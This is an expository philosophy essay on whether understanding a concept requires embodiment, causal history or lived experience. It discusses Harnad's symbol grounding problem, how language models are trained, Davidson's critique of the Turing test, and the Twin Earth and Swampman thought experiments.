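# Does Understanding a Concept Require Embodied, Lived Experience? Causal History, Meaning and Machine Competence

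## What the question asks

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what it takes to understand a concept. Some hold that a thinker can grasp what water, pain or grief is only through a suitable history of dealing with such things, and some philosophers add that the thinker needs senses, a body or feelings. Others hold that the right abilities are enough, however the thinker acquired them. The dispute is much older than computers, but language models have made it a practical one. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can converse about almost any subject, and people ask them for advice on matters that, as far as anyone can tell, no program has lived through.

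A cook, a student and a language model each produce the sentence "A burn from a hot pan goes on hurting long after you let go." The cook burned her palm last year, the student has never had a burn and knows about them from first-aid manuals, and the model is replying to a question. The sentence is true each time. The cook remembers the pain, while the student can only draw on similar experiences, such as leaning on a hot radiator or stubbing her toe. A model that learned only from text has no skin and no such experiences, yet it can explain why a very deep burn may hurt less than a shallow one (it destroys the nerve endings), which the cook may not know. The question is what each of them understands by "burn".

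### What "understanding" can mean

The answer depends on the sense of "understand", and writers on machine understanding use the word for at least three different things.

One is being able to refer to the right thing. When the student says "burn", she refers to burns and not rashes. Speakers can do this while knowing very little about the thing. A patient who repeats her doctor's word "pancreatitis" is talking about pancreatitis even if she could not point to her pancreas, because she uses the word with the meaning it has for people who know more. Philosophers call this deference. Possessing a concept means being able to think about a kind of thing as that kind, and it comes in degrees, from deferential use like the patient's to full grasp.

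Reasoning well with the concept takes more. Someone who can do it infers from "he has a burn" that heat, a chemical, an electric current or radiation damaged his skin, expects him to flinch if anyone touches it, and knows that cool running water helps and butter does not. On one theory of meaning, conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its content from its place in a web of inferences like these. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss this theory alongside theories based on reference. They cite Piantadosi and Hill's point in its favour that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though it is hard to say what in the world they refer to. They also list problems with the theory, including that a change anywhere in the web could change every meaning in it.

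Understanding a concept can also mean knowing what an experience is like. In *I, Large Language Model* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the physiologist Thiago França imagines a woman born without taste or smell who studies gastronomy. She reads every description of flavour she can and works out how ingredients combine. Eventually her descriptions of dishes, including ones nobody has cooked, match what other people taste. She refers to flavours and reasons about them superbly, but França doubts that she experiences much while she writes, beyond analogies borrowed from her other senses. By contrast, a baby who touches a stove learns what a burn feels like but has no word for it and no idea what to do.

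In his debate slides *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) separated behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He allowed that the language models of the time might behave as if they understood without having any such experience. He answered "mu", the Zen reply that declines a question, when it came to whether they understand, because he thought that past a certain point the dispute is about words. He may be right, but people still want different things from an adviser. A hospital that needs correct instructions for treating burns wants good reasoning, while a burned patient may want to talk to someone who has been through it.

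### History, body and feeling

Philosophers also propose different requirements. People often treat these as one requirement because a human being tends to meet them all at once. In her accident, the cook touched a hot pan, felt it through the skin and nerves of her hand, and was in pain.

A thinker's causal history is the past interactions with things and other speakers that led it to use words as it does. Embodiment is having a body that senses and acts. Lived experience is having gone through something oneself, including how it felt.

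A spam filter has a history, because years of real messages and users' corrections shaped how it sorts mail. It has no body, and few people suppose that sorting mail feels like anything to it. A newly built robot with heat sensors in its fingers has a body but can lack both history and feeling. If its engineers wrote the control program by hand and have only just switched it on, it pulls back from a hot plate at the first touch without having learned from any plate, and there is no particular reason to think that it feels the heat.

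There is some evidence that people can have a feeling without the matching body part or past experience. *Digging into CTM's consciousness* (2025), a paper on machine consciousness, describes a study by the psychologist Ronald Melzack and colleagues of people born with a missing or incomplete limb. Around 20% of them developed a phantom, a vivid sense of a limb they had never had. These people have the rest of their bodies, and most have presumably watched others use the limb they lack, so the study is evidence only about feeling without that limb.

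The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence suddenly, fully formed, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch one another. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that the floating man still has the capacity to see and touch but is not using it. So he has no past and no present contact with the world, but he does have a body. Removing the body too requires imagining a mind aware only of its own thinking, and philosophers disagree about whether such a mind could exist.

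A person can also have working skin and a long record of burns, lack only the feeling of pain, and so not know what the cook knows. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with an inherited inability to feel physical pain. All had normal intellect and a normal sense of touch, pressure and itch. They could tell large differences in temperature and recognise spicy food as "hot", but they couldn't tell when heat became harmful, for example when food was hot enough to scald, and this put them at risk of injury.

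Some of the confusion comes from the word "sense". Chalmers distinguishes three elements in it: input from the outside world, conscious experience, and a picture-like form of mental representation. Ordinary seeing involves all three, but input and experience can occur separately. Someone who imagines a red wall has the experience without the input, while in unconscious perception a person receives input but doesn't experience it. Giving a language model a camera therefore provides input but doesn't settle whether the model has conscious experience.

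### How a condition can matter

If history, a body or feeling matters to understanding, it could be part of what understanding is, just as a banknote's origin is part of what makes it genuine. A banknote is genuine only if the right authority issued it, so even a perfect copy made by someone else is a forgery.

Lived experience could instead be just the way humans happen to acquire understanding. Most people once became immune to measles by catching it, but a vaccine produces equally real immunity. Past illness can still be evidence of immunity. A doctor who hears that a patient had measles as a child has a reason to think the patient is immune, without a blood test.

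Chalmers observes that when philosophers say thought is grounded in the senses, they usually mean that sensing is part of what thinking is, which is a constitutive claim. Cognitive scientists sometimes mean that and sometimes make a causal claim about where thoughts come from. The difference matters a great deal for machines. If having felt pain is part of understanding pain, then a machine that has never felt pain does not understand it, however well it scores on tests. If feeling pain is only the way humans come to understand it, the question is whether some kind of training offers another way. And if having felt pain is mainly our evidence that someone understands it, then with a machine that hasn't felt pain we lack a familiar reason to trust that it understands and have to rely on other reasons.

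Empiricist theories of concepts make the constitutive claim about the senses, since they hold that concepts are built out of sensory experience. The philosopher Donald Davidson argues that a conversation cannot show what a machine means, because history is part of meaning and the conversation gives no evidence of the machine's history.

These claims are easy to confuse. If everyone who understood pain had felt it, that would tell us how people come to understand pain, but it would not yet show that the feeling is part of the understanding. Similarly, nearly everyone caught measles before there was a vaccine, but that did not show that immunity consists in having had the disease. Refuting one claim also need not refute another. A machine that came to understand burns in some unusual way would show that the human way is not the only one, but we might still have good reason to be more confident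 that the cook understands them.

### Harnad's dictionary

Doubts about machines that have access only to words usually lead back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and the question of grounding, which is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) is about symbolic AI, meaning programs that rearrange symbols by explicit rules that respond only to the symbols' shapes. A person can read such a program's output as being about horses, but Harnad argued that its meaning is then "parasitic" on the meanings in the reader's head, like the meaning of a printed book. He asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

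Harnad's example was learning Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings. English dictionaries contain the same loops. *Automatic detection of semantic primitives using optimization based on genetic algorithm* gives a short example in which "pact" leads to "agreement", "agreement" to "treaty", and "treaty" back to "pact". An English reader gets out of the loop because she eventually reaches a word she already knows. Harnad thought that learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it, with the help of a first language and knowledge of the world. He thought that learning it this way as a first language would be impossible, and that this was closer to the position of a machine that has only symbols.

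Harnad's remedy was to tie some symbols to the senses. To use the word "horse", a system would need internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, so that it could compare one view with another. It would also need a detector, probably learned, for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. "Horse" would then name whatever the detector picks out. The system could acquire other words through descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z", provided that Y and Z were already connected to the world.

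Not every word needs a direct tie, then, and later researchers have asked how few would do. *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* describes a minimal grounding set, a smallest set of words from which all the others in a vocabulary can be defined. A vocabulary may have more than one such set. *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* takes up a similar question about the statistics of word use, for pleasant and unpleasant words. The statistics can sort words by whether they are closer to "positive" or to "negative", but they cannot show which group is the good one. That information has to come from another source for at least a few words, and each remaining word can then take its value from its nearest neighbour.

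Language models differ from the programs Harnad had in mind in 1990. They are neural networks, which he then hoped would be part of the solution, and they represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Training moves the vectors of words that appear in similar contexts close together. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same problem still arises, because a system may do no more than relate numbers to other numbers, just as it may only relate symbols to other symbols. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) likewise holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding.

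They disagree about the solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that tying a word to a stored sensory image connects one internal item to another, and doesn't explain how the image comes to be about anything outside the system. They call the tie to sensory images "sensorimotor grounding" and the tie to things in the world "referential grounding", and complain that writers on the subject often confuse the two.

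### How a language model learns

A language model begins as a network of artificial neurons with random connection strengths, or weights. In pretraining, developers feed it text, often trillions of words, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "She held her burned hand under cold running", it might learn to give "water" a high probability. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses the training goal as maximising the sum over all positions i of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network can use, and Θ stands for the weights. The resulting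 model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to make it usable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods: further training on chosen examples, rewards for outputs that people prefer, and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, rewards for outputs that prove correct. Multimodal models learn from images or sound as well as text.

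A text-only model's past with burns thus consists of sentences that people wrote about them and whatever post-training added, such as sample answers and people's judgments of the model's own answers. Whether this amounts to contact with burns is contested. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. They call this the redescription fallacy. The training goal shaped the network but does not fully describe what the network came to do, and post-training adds further goals.

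### Performance and competence

The result of testing a trained model can be interpreted in more than one way. Performance is what a system does on given tasks, while competence is the underlying ability that would carry over to new ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who describes competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, prefer a wording that does not presuppose human-like knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

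Competence and performance can each occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without the competence, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly. A program with a giant table of stored sums gets every sum in the table right but cannot add. As an example of the opposite case, Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which Hu and Frank tested language models on grammar. The models often did worse when asked outright which of two sentences was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence.

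A high mark in a first-aid exam might mean that a model can work out how to treat burns, or that the exam questions were in its training text. If its answers are still right when we change the patient, the cause of the burn and the wording of the question, that is evidence of competence at treating burns. This evidence does not settle whether the model knows what a burn feels like, since França's gastronomer could pass any written exam on flavour.

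## Davidson's argument that a conversation cannot show what a machine means

A written exam and a conversation supply the same sort of evidence, words given in answer to words. Donald Davidson (1990) argued in *Turing's Test* that such evidence, however good, leaves open what a machine means and even whether it means anything. He was criticizing Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation, which he thought hides from the interrogator what she would need to know to interpret a machine at all. He was not hostile to the idea of thinking machines.

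### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the proposal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman she cannot see, and tries to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to mislead her. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

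Typing excludes from Turing's test whatever he considered irrelevant to thought, such as voice, looks and skin. Davidson had some sympathy with this. If he discovered that his best friend had hatched from an egg or was made of silicon, he would still believe that his friend could think. He also rejected the common charge that the test presupposes a damaging form of behaviourism, such as the doctrine that statements about minds are really statements about behaviour. On Davidson's reading, Turing assumed only that the evidence for thought must be open to other people, an assumption we also need in order to tell whether other people think.

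He was less happy with the contest itself. Even a pebble wired up to give no reply could take part, and it might not do badly, since the interrogator could mistake it for "an especially truculent woman". The result also depends too much on tactics and on how clever the human competitor is. The first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, supports this criticism. According to *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (Akoğlan, 2024), five of the ten judges took a program called PC Therapist for a human. Its replies were incoherent, but its programmer had given it a whimsical manner.

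### One hidden object

Davidson therefore dropped the human competitor. In his modified test, the interrogator types questions to a single hidden object and decides whether it is thinking, so an object could pass even if anyone could tell it from a person. Turing had already described a similar test, pointing out that examiners use the game with one player missing, under the name of *viva voce*, to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his imagined example, the examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet why it chose "a summer's day" over "a spring day", and it replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan.

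Suppose the hidden object's sentences are grammatical, its answers fit the questions and one another, and it seems to know a good deal about the world. Davidson says this could hardly be an accident. In his view, knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for the answers, and we would have no better evidence of that if a person were giving them. So he grants that thought is responsible for the answers.

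It doesn't follow that the object did the thinking. Someone might be reading the questions and typing the replies. The interrogator can rule this out if we tell her, truthfully, that nobody is. But a programmer who understood English may have worked out beforehand which words should follow which, and built those connections into the machine. The machine would then have only syntax, the rules for combining words with words. The programmer would have supplied the semantics, the connections between words and things. The answers on the screen would have a meaning, but the machine would mean nothing by them, any more than the printed book in Harnad's comparison does.

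The argument so far has these steps:

1. We can usually tell that something thinks without knowing what it thinks, for example by seeing that it is a human being. The screen prevents this, so the interrogator needs evidence of particular thoughts.
2. The only evidence she has is the object's words, and these reveal its thoughts only if the object means something by them.
3. She can tell that it means something only if she can tell what it means.
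4. What it means depends on causal connections between its words and things in the world.
5. A typed conversation does not show her those connections.

Davidson concludes that she cannot tell whether the object thinks.

Archaeologists have been sure that an inscription was writing long before anyone could read it, so the interrogator might likewise be able to know that the object means something without knowing what it means. But the archaeologists knew that people had carved the inscription, and the interrogator has no such knowledge about the object. The patterns in its replies would show her only that thought was involved somewhere in producing them, which Davidson has already granted.

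This part of the argument is mostly about evidence. Only the claim that meaning depends on causal connections with things is about what meaning is. Davidson differs here from the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room is a better-known objection to Turing. Searle imagined himself shut in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for arranging characters he did not understand. As Akoğlan points out, both philosophers distinguish syntax from semantics, but Searle required the machine to have causal powers equal to a brain's. Davidson objected that the interrogator sees too little of what is *outside* the machine.

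### The object in the open

Davidson describes two ways of learning what other people mean. The first is to see that they are people and infer that they learned their language in the usual way, by hearing words in the presence of things, so that their words connect with the world roughly as other speakers' words do. The second is to watch them, as a traveller with no dictionary or translator has to, and notice what they say when it starts to rain or a dog runs past. The interrogator cannot assume that a machine learned language in the usual way, so she has to use the second way.

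In the third version of the test, the interrogator can therefore see the object. She questions it while both of them face the same dogs, cups and changes in the weather, and checks how its answers depend on what is there. Davidson calls this a three-way interaction among the object, the interrogator and a shared world, and in other writings he calls it triangulation.

The object's body now matters, although Turing had tried to exclude it. The object must be able to respond to many of the things the interrogator can notice, and she must be able to see it respond. Davidson doesn't insist on human sense organs. He remarks that blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people, and that there are many ways to express an emotion. But he thinks that if the object differed too much from us in what it could perceive, its size or how it moved, this would limit both communication and thought.

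Davidson makes two claims about the connections between words and things. The object being questioned must have these connections to mean anything, and the interrogator must observe them, or learn of them in some other way, to know what it means. A machine in a locked room with a camera pointed at the street might meet the first requirement even though the interrogator outside does not know what it means.

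### Dogs and cogs

Suppose that the watching goes as well as possible, and the object applies "dog" to dogs, "rain" to rain, and so on through the language. The interrogator infers that its linguistic dispositions are like her own. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. Davidson means that the two are inclined to hold the same sentences true in the same circumstances. They need not be inclined to utter the same words on the same occasions, since one may be more talkative than the other.

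Davidson also supposes that the interrogator is right to infer that the machine's dispositions match hers in the relevant ways, so his argument does not depend on a trick, a hidden fault or too short a period of observation. He still denies that this match settles what the machine means, because that depends on how it acquired those dispositions. When a person is disposed to call dogs "dogs", we can assume that the disposition came from past dealings with dogs, at least in basic cases where the word was not learned from other words. We cannot assume this with a computer. Its makers may have given it sensors and a program that cause it to respond "That's a dog" when someone asks and a dog is in range. That response depends on somebody's knowledge of dogs, but not necessarily the computer's.

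Davidson illustrates the point with a man who has never seen or heard of a dog. The man has met only cogs, which are different animals that look and behave exactly like dogs, and he calls them "dogs". One day he meets a real dog and says "That's a dog." According to Davidson, he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. No test of his present responses would reveal the mistake, since he has the same linguistic dispositions as someone who learned the word from dogs. Davidson takes the argument from Hilary Putnam, whose better-known version, Twin Earth, concerns water.

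If we accept this verdict, two speakers with the same dispositions can mean different things because their pasts differ. This is a claim about what meaning is, and a version of semantic externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. One could reject the verdict and say that the man's word applies to anything that looks and behaves like that, dogs included, so he was right. That reply is less attractive for words like "dog", which we use for a biological kind whatever its members look like, than for "pet".

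The example also proves less than Davidson needs, because the man who learned from cogs has a history and means something definite by his word. His case shows that a different past can give a word a different meaning, but not that someone with no relevant past would mean nothing. Davidson goes straight from this man to a computer that has never experienced a dog and has no memory of dogs. He says it cannot mean dog by "dog", and that there is "no reason to think it means anything at all". The first claim is about what meaning requires, but the second is about our evidence. Lacking a reason to think the computer means something is not the same as having a reason to think it means nothing.

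### From behaviour to the past

When the interrogator infers the machine's dispositions from its behaviour, she is using ordinary induction. She has seen it respond correctly to forty dogs and expects it to respond correctly to the next. She could be wrong, perhaps because it fails on greyhounds, but more observation would help her find the mistake.

More observation of this kind would not help the interrogator get from the machine's dispositions to its meaning. The man who learned from cogs would say "dog" when shown a thousand more dogs, just like everyone else. If Davidson is right, the interrogator could know all of the machine's present dispositions and still not know where they came from, which partly fixes what the machine means.

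The interrogator could fill the gap if she could infer the machine's past from its behaviour. This usually works with human beings, because almost the only way a person comes to talk about dogs as we do is by learning from dogs and from other speakers. An artefact might have come to behave the same way through years of learning, through a program that someone wrote by hand, or by receiving a copy of another machine's memory, so its behaviour alone is a poor guide to its past. This is again a problem of evidence, and it would disappear if someone reliable told the interrogator how the machine acquired its behaviour. Davidson allows for this when he says that we have no basis for guessing how a computer acquired its dispositions "unless we are told, or can observe it in action over time".

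### What Davidson concedes

Davidson says that nothing in his argument suggests that a computer might not think. In the next essay in the same collection, *Representation and Interpretation*, he asks what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker. He concludes that neither birth nor biological material is necessary, so a person could be made of silicon, provided it worked in the same way. The right history is necessary, though something made in a factory could have it. An exact copy of Davidson that lightning produced in a swamp would, on his view, have no thoughts because it would lack that history. An artefact can think only if it can learn, and has learned, from causal interactions with the world.

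Davidson allows that thoughtfulness comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child. He admits that it is unclear how much like a person a thinking object must be, or what kind of history thinking or meaning requires, but he finds our intuitions clear enough in some cases. Nobody born long after the American Civil War can remember it, however much they have heard about it, and nobody knows a person they have never seen, talked to or corresponded with.

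These examples set very different standards. Remembering a war requires having been alive at the time, but letters can be enough to know a person. A student born in 2005 can't remember the Civil War, but she can think about it and mean that war when she writes "the Civil War" in an essay. The examples show that some states of mind require a particular kind of past, but not that meaning something by a word requires contact as direct as memory does.

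Davidson's last concession is that long acquaintance can make up for an unknown past. He allows that we could understand an artefact's mind, if it has one, but says this would take longer, "long enough for some history to be observed". An observer who doesn't know the machine's past can watch it acquire a new history as it encounters dogs, makes mistakes about some of them, and changes when people correct it. This presumably works only if those encounters affect its later responses. If its engineers have fixed the program so that no encounter can alter it, the observer will keep seeing the same dispositions and learn nothing about where they came from.

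### Concepts that may not need contact

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some concepts require causal contact. He imagines Robo-John, an artificial being that behaves exactly like a man called John, and agrees that Robo-John cannot mean Plato by "Plato", because it has no suitable causal connection with Plato. But he argues that a being that cannot think about Plato may still be able to think. We are thinking when we dream of unicorns and goblins, even though our dreams are not about anything real. A brain in a vat, which receives the same signals as an ordinary brain but from an artificial source, could have such dreams too.

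A defender of Davidson might answer that even a dream about a four-legged creature uses the concepts of a leg, a creature and movement, and that these need contact with real legs and creatures. In reply, Kuczynski asks you to imagine discovering that you have always been a brain in a vat. You would conclude that there was no Plato behind your thoughts about Plato, but hardly that you had never known what a leg was, because a leg is whatever does a certain job for an animal, and you know what that job is. Mathematics is an even harder case for Davidson. A brain in a vat that matched Einstein's would surely be no worse at mathematics than Einstein, even though it had never touched anything.

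Kuczynski supports this with a point about logic. The thought that the cat Toonces is chasing the dog Fido involves two particular animals. Take the animals out and what remains is the thought that some creature with pointy ears is chasing some creature with floppy ears, or in symbols

∃x ∃y (Pointy(x) ∧ Floppy(y) ∧ Chases(x, y)).

Grasping this formula needs no contact with Toonces or Fido. He argues that if we could remove every particular object and kind from a thought in the same way, grasping what remained would need no contact with anything. He admits that it is an open question whether any thoughts are that pure, and suggests the principles of mathematics and logic as candidates. The formula still contains "pointy", "floppy" and "chases", and a follower of Davidson will say that these words also got their meaning from contact with things.

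The objection is partly misdirected, because Kuczynski presents Davidson as concluding that Turing's machine does not think, whereas Davidson concludes that the interrogator cannot tell whether it does. The objection does count against Davidson's general statement that "thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort", which applies to thoughts about mathematics as well as thoughts about dogs. The companion essay makes the more cautious claim that a brain without a suitable history could have no ordinary thoughts about ordinary objects. Davidson could add, as he does in that essay, that nothing can have just one belief. A computer that displays the departure time of a flight from Turin does not know when the flight leaves, because it does not know what a flight is or where Turin is. A being with only mathematical thoughts may be impossible for the same sort of reason, though Chalmers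 argues that sophisticated thinkers with no capacity to sense could exist in principle, with a limited range of thoughts.

The brain in the vat also has a weakness as a counterexample. It has received signals for years, so it has a past of a sort, and it may have acquired its concept of a leg from that past. A being that formed by chance in a sandstorm, which Kuczynski mentions in passing, would be a better test because it would have no such past.

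So the case for a history requirement is good for names such as "Plato" and kinds such as dogs, but much weaker for legs and numbers. Pain is harder to place. If we define it by what it does, as a state that injury usually causes and that makes people pull away, it resembles "leg". If we define it by how it feels, Davidson's argument does not help much either, because he requires a history of causal contact, and a person can have contact with pain without feeling it. A nurse who was born unable to feel pain, but who had dealt with people in pain every day for thirty years, would have had plenty of this contact. Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it does not show that understanding pain requires having been in pain.

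### Whether Turing claimed more than evidence

Another reply to Davidson is that Turing never said a good conversation guarantees thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that Turing treated conversation as important evidence of thought but did not make success in the game logically sufficient for it. Kuczynski, by contrast, reads Turing as saying that a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a thinker *is* a thinker.

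Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, rejects two standard interpretations of Turing's test. The behaviourist interpretation is that intelligence is simply a disposition to give sensible answers. She objects that the game measures the interrogator's reaction, not the machine's behaviour, and the interrogator may just be gullible. The inductive interpretation, which she illustrates with the philosopher James Moor's view, is that passing a rigorous test gives us good grounds for believing that the machine has inner processes that amount to thinking. She objects that Turing was not trying to detect inner processes. In a 1952 radio discussion, he agreed with his colleague Max Newman that the judges may not "go behind the scenes" to criticise the machine's method.

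The example of the cogs suggests that dispositions do not fix *what* someone thinks, but it is a weaker objection to the behaviourist interpretation than it seems. The man who learned from cogs thinks as well as anybody, so a behaviourist can accept the example and still hold that the right dispositions are enough for thinking *something*.

The inductive interpretation gives Turing a better defence. We have only fallible evidence about other people's minds too, and Turing remarked that in practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Davidson's argument suggests why the same conversation might be worth less when it comes from a machine. We can put the point in terms of odds. Let M be the hypothesis that the machine itself means what it types, and B the hypothesis that it has only borrowed connections between words. After the conversation,

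P(M | answers) / P(B | answers) = [P(answers | M) / P(answers | B)] × [P(M) / P(B)].

If a machine with borrowed connections would give equally good answers, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the conversation does not change the odds. With a human being, B is so unlikely to begin with that we can ignore it.

The strength of a conversation as evidence therefore depends on how likely borrowed connections are to produce good answers. Davidson says that it is "perfectly possible" that a programmer supplied them. That shows that the interrogator cannot be certain, but not that the conversation is worthless as evidence. Turing's oral examination would expose a machine that merely played a recording of someone reading a sonnet. To survive an hour of unexpected questions on any subject, a machine would need very subtle connections, and in 1990 nobody had any idea how to write them all down. If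 a machine had done well in such a conversation then, that would have been fairly good evidence that it relied on more than a programmer's list. It would not necessarily have been equally good evidence of meaning, since there might be other ways of getting such connections without meaning anything.

Proudfoot's own interpretation brings Turing and Davidson closer together. She thinks Turing treated intelligence somewhat as many philosophers treat colour. They hold that a thing is red if it looks red to normal viewers in normal conditions, and on Turing's view a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. Davidson agreed with Turing that the only test of thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the thinker. On this reading, they disagree about the conditions in which the interpreter should judge, because Davidson thought typed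 messages were an inadequate basis for judging a mind.

### Applying the essay to language models

Language models have since passed versions of Turing's test (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes how people have reacted. Some who believe the models passed infer that they show signs of thinking, while others say the models passed but are still not intelligent. The result is consistent with Davidson's view. In 1990 he thought Turing's prediction about five-minute conversations was probably right, but denied that it showed much about thought.

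Davidson's programmer has no direct counterpart in a language model, because nobody wrote down the connections between words that the model uses. They come from training on text by a vast number of people. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) offers a way of putting those writers in the programmer's place. A photocopy of a letter has meaning because a causal chain connects it to the original, even if nobody supervises the copying. A simple program that chooses each word according to what followed the previous 999 words in its source texts will in practice reproduce whole passages, so its output has meaning in the same way. Programs that draw single words and put them in a new order are a less straightforward case, but the paper argues that a causal chain can give each of their words a borrowed meaning too. If an account like this holds for language models,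 their sentences could be meaningful even though the models mean nothing by them, which is the possibility Davidson raised about his hidden object.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also moves the question away from the model's mind. Earlier writers had asked whether language models satisfy theories of how *thoughts* come to be about things. He proposes asking whether they satisfy theories of how *words* do, such as Gareth Evans's account of how a community keeps a name in use. A model could then use words meaningfully without our first having to show that it has thoughts. Davidson tied meaning and thought more closely together. He held that a computer is the thoughtful cause of its answers only if it means something by them, and he treated meaningful speech as enough to show that the speaker thinks.

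Akoğlan applies the essay to language models most directly. She writes that these models learn only from language and lack the experience of the outside world that using language requires. She leaves open whether they can think, now or in the future, but concludes that we have no good way of telling, even if everyone agrees that a model has passed Turing's test. She argues that this will remain so until people and models can be observed together in a shared world. She suggests that a robot that senses and acts, or perhaps a multimodal model, might make this possible.

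That would meet Davidson's demand that we watch the machine respond to things. But even if a robot looks around a park and correctly says "dog", and so has the right dispositions, he would still ask how it acquired them. Its interrogator may be better placed to find out than the one he imagined, because the robot's developers can tell her a good deal about what they trained it on. If they say it learned "dog" from captioned photographs and many millions of sentences by people who had met dogs, she still has to decide whether that history is enough for the robot to mean dog, and watching it for longer will not settle the question.

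## Whether an exact copy with no past could think

A robot that learned "dog" from captioned photographs has a history, whether or not it is the right one. Philosophers have imagined a being with no history, whose brain exactly matches that of someone who has lived for decades. If this being could think, a past is only the usual way to become a thinker; otherwise, even a perfect copy of a thinker's brain is not enough. The best-known example is Swampman, a replica made by lightning, which Davidson offered as a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth.

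### Twin Earth

In 1975, Putnam imagined a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula from H₂O, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants drink it and call it "water". A woman on Earth has a twin there who matches her molecule for molecule, ignoring the water in their bodies. Neither knows any chemistry. Putnam held that the woman on Earth refers to H₂O when she says "water", while her twin refers to XYZ.

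Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, sets out the rest of the argument for Putnam's claim that meanings "just ain't in the head". The twins are thinking about different substances, so their thoughts have different contents. But the twins are physical duplicates, so what is inside their heads cannot fully determine what they think.

One could insist that "water", like "dog", covers anything with the right look and uses. Davidson admitted this, but thought the general point did not depend on one word.

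The twins differ in both their past and present surroundings, so the story does not yet show that the *past* matters. If they swapped planets in their sleep, the woman from Earth would wake up, look at a glass of XYZ and say "Here's a glass of water." Davidson thought she would be wrong, because she learned the word from H₂O. If he is right, what she means by "water" depends more on her history than on her present surroundings, at least at first. After forty years on Twin Earth, her word would presumably apply to XYZ.

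Both women still mean something by "water", so their case, like that of the man who learned "dog" from cogs, shows only that different pasts can produce different meanings.

### Swampman

In a 1987 essay about how people know their own thoughts, Davidson described a being with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference.

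Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman remembers his house or recognises his friends, since it has never met them. He also argued that it does not mean what he did by "house", because it did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. He could not see how Swampman could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

The claims about remembering and recognising are the safest. Leclerc explains them with an idea from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, that some properties are "rooted" outside the time at which a thing has them. A property G is rooted in this way if, necessarily, anything that has it at one time also exists at another:

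□∀x∀t [G(x, t) → ∃t′ (t′ ≠ t ∧ x exists at t′)].

Being divorced is an example of a rooted property, since nobody can be divorced in the first instant of their existence. Nobody can remember Davidson's father in that instant either, though they might seem to. Leclerc counts knowing what a word means as a rooted property too, citing Gilbert Ryle's remark that to know something, in one sense, is to have learned it and not forgotten it. This step is easier to dispute, because Chisholm's definition of a rooted property doesn't establish that understanding "house" is one. If any knowledge is inborn, as many philosophers have believed, then someone can know something without having learned it.

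Davidson used sunburn to explain how identical brains could differ in what they think. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A lamp could put someone else's skin in exactly the same condition without giving them sunburn. Similarly, a belief can be a state of the brain and yet be about houses only because of what caused it.

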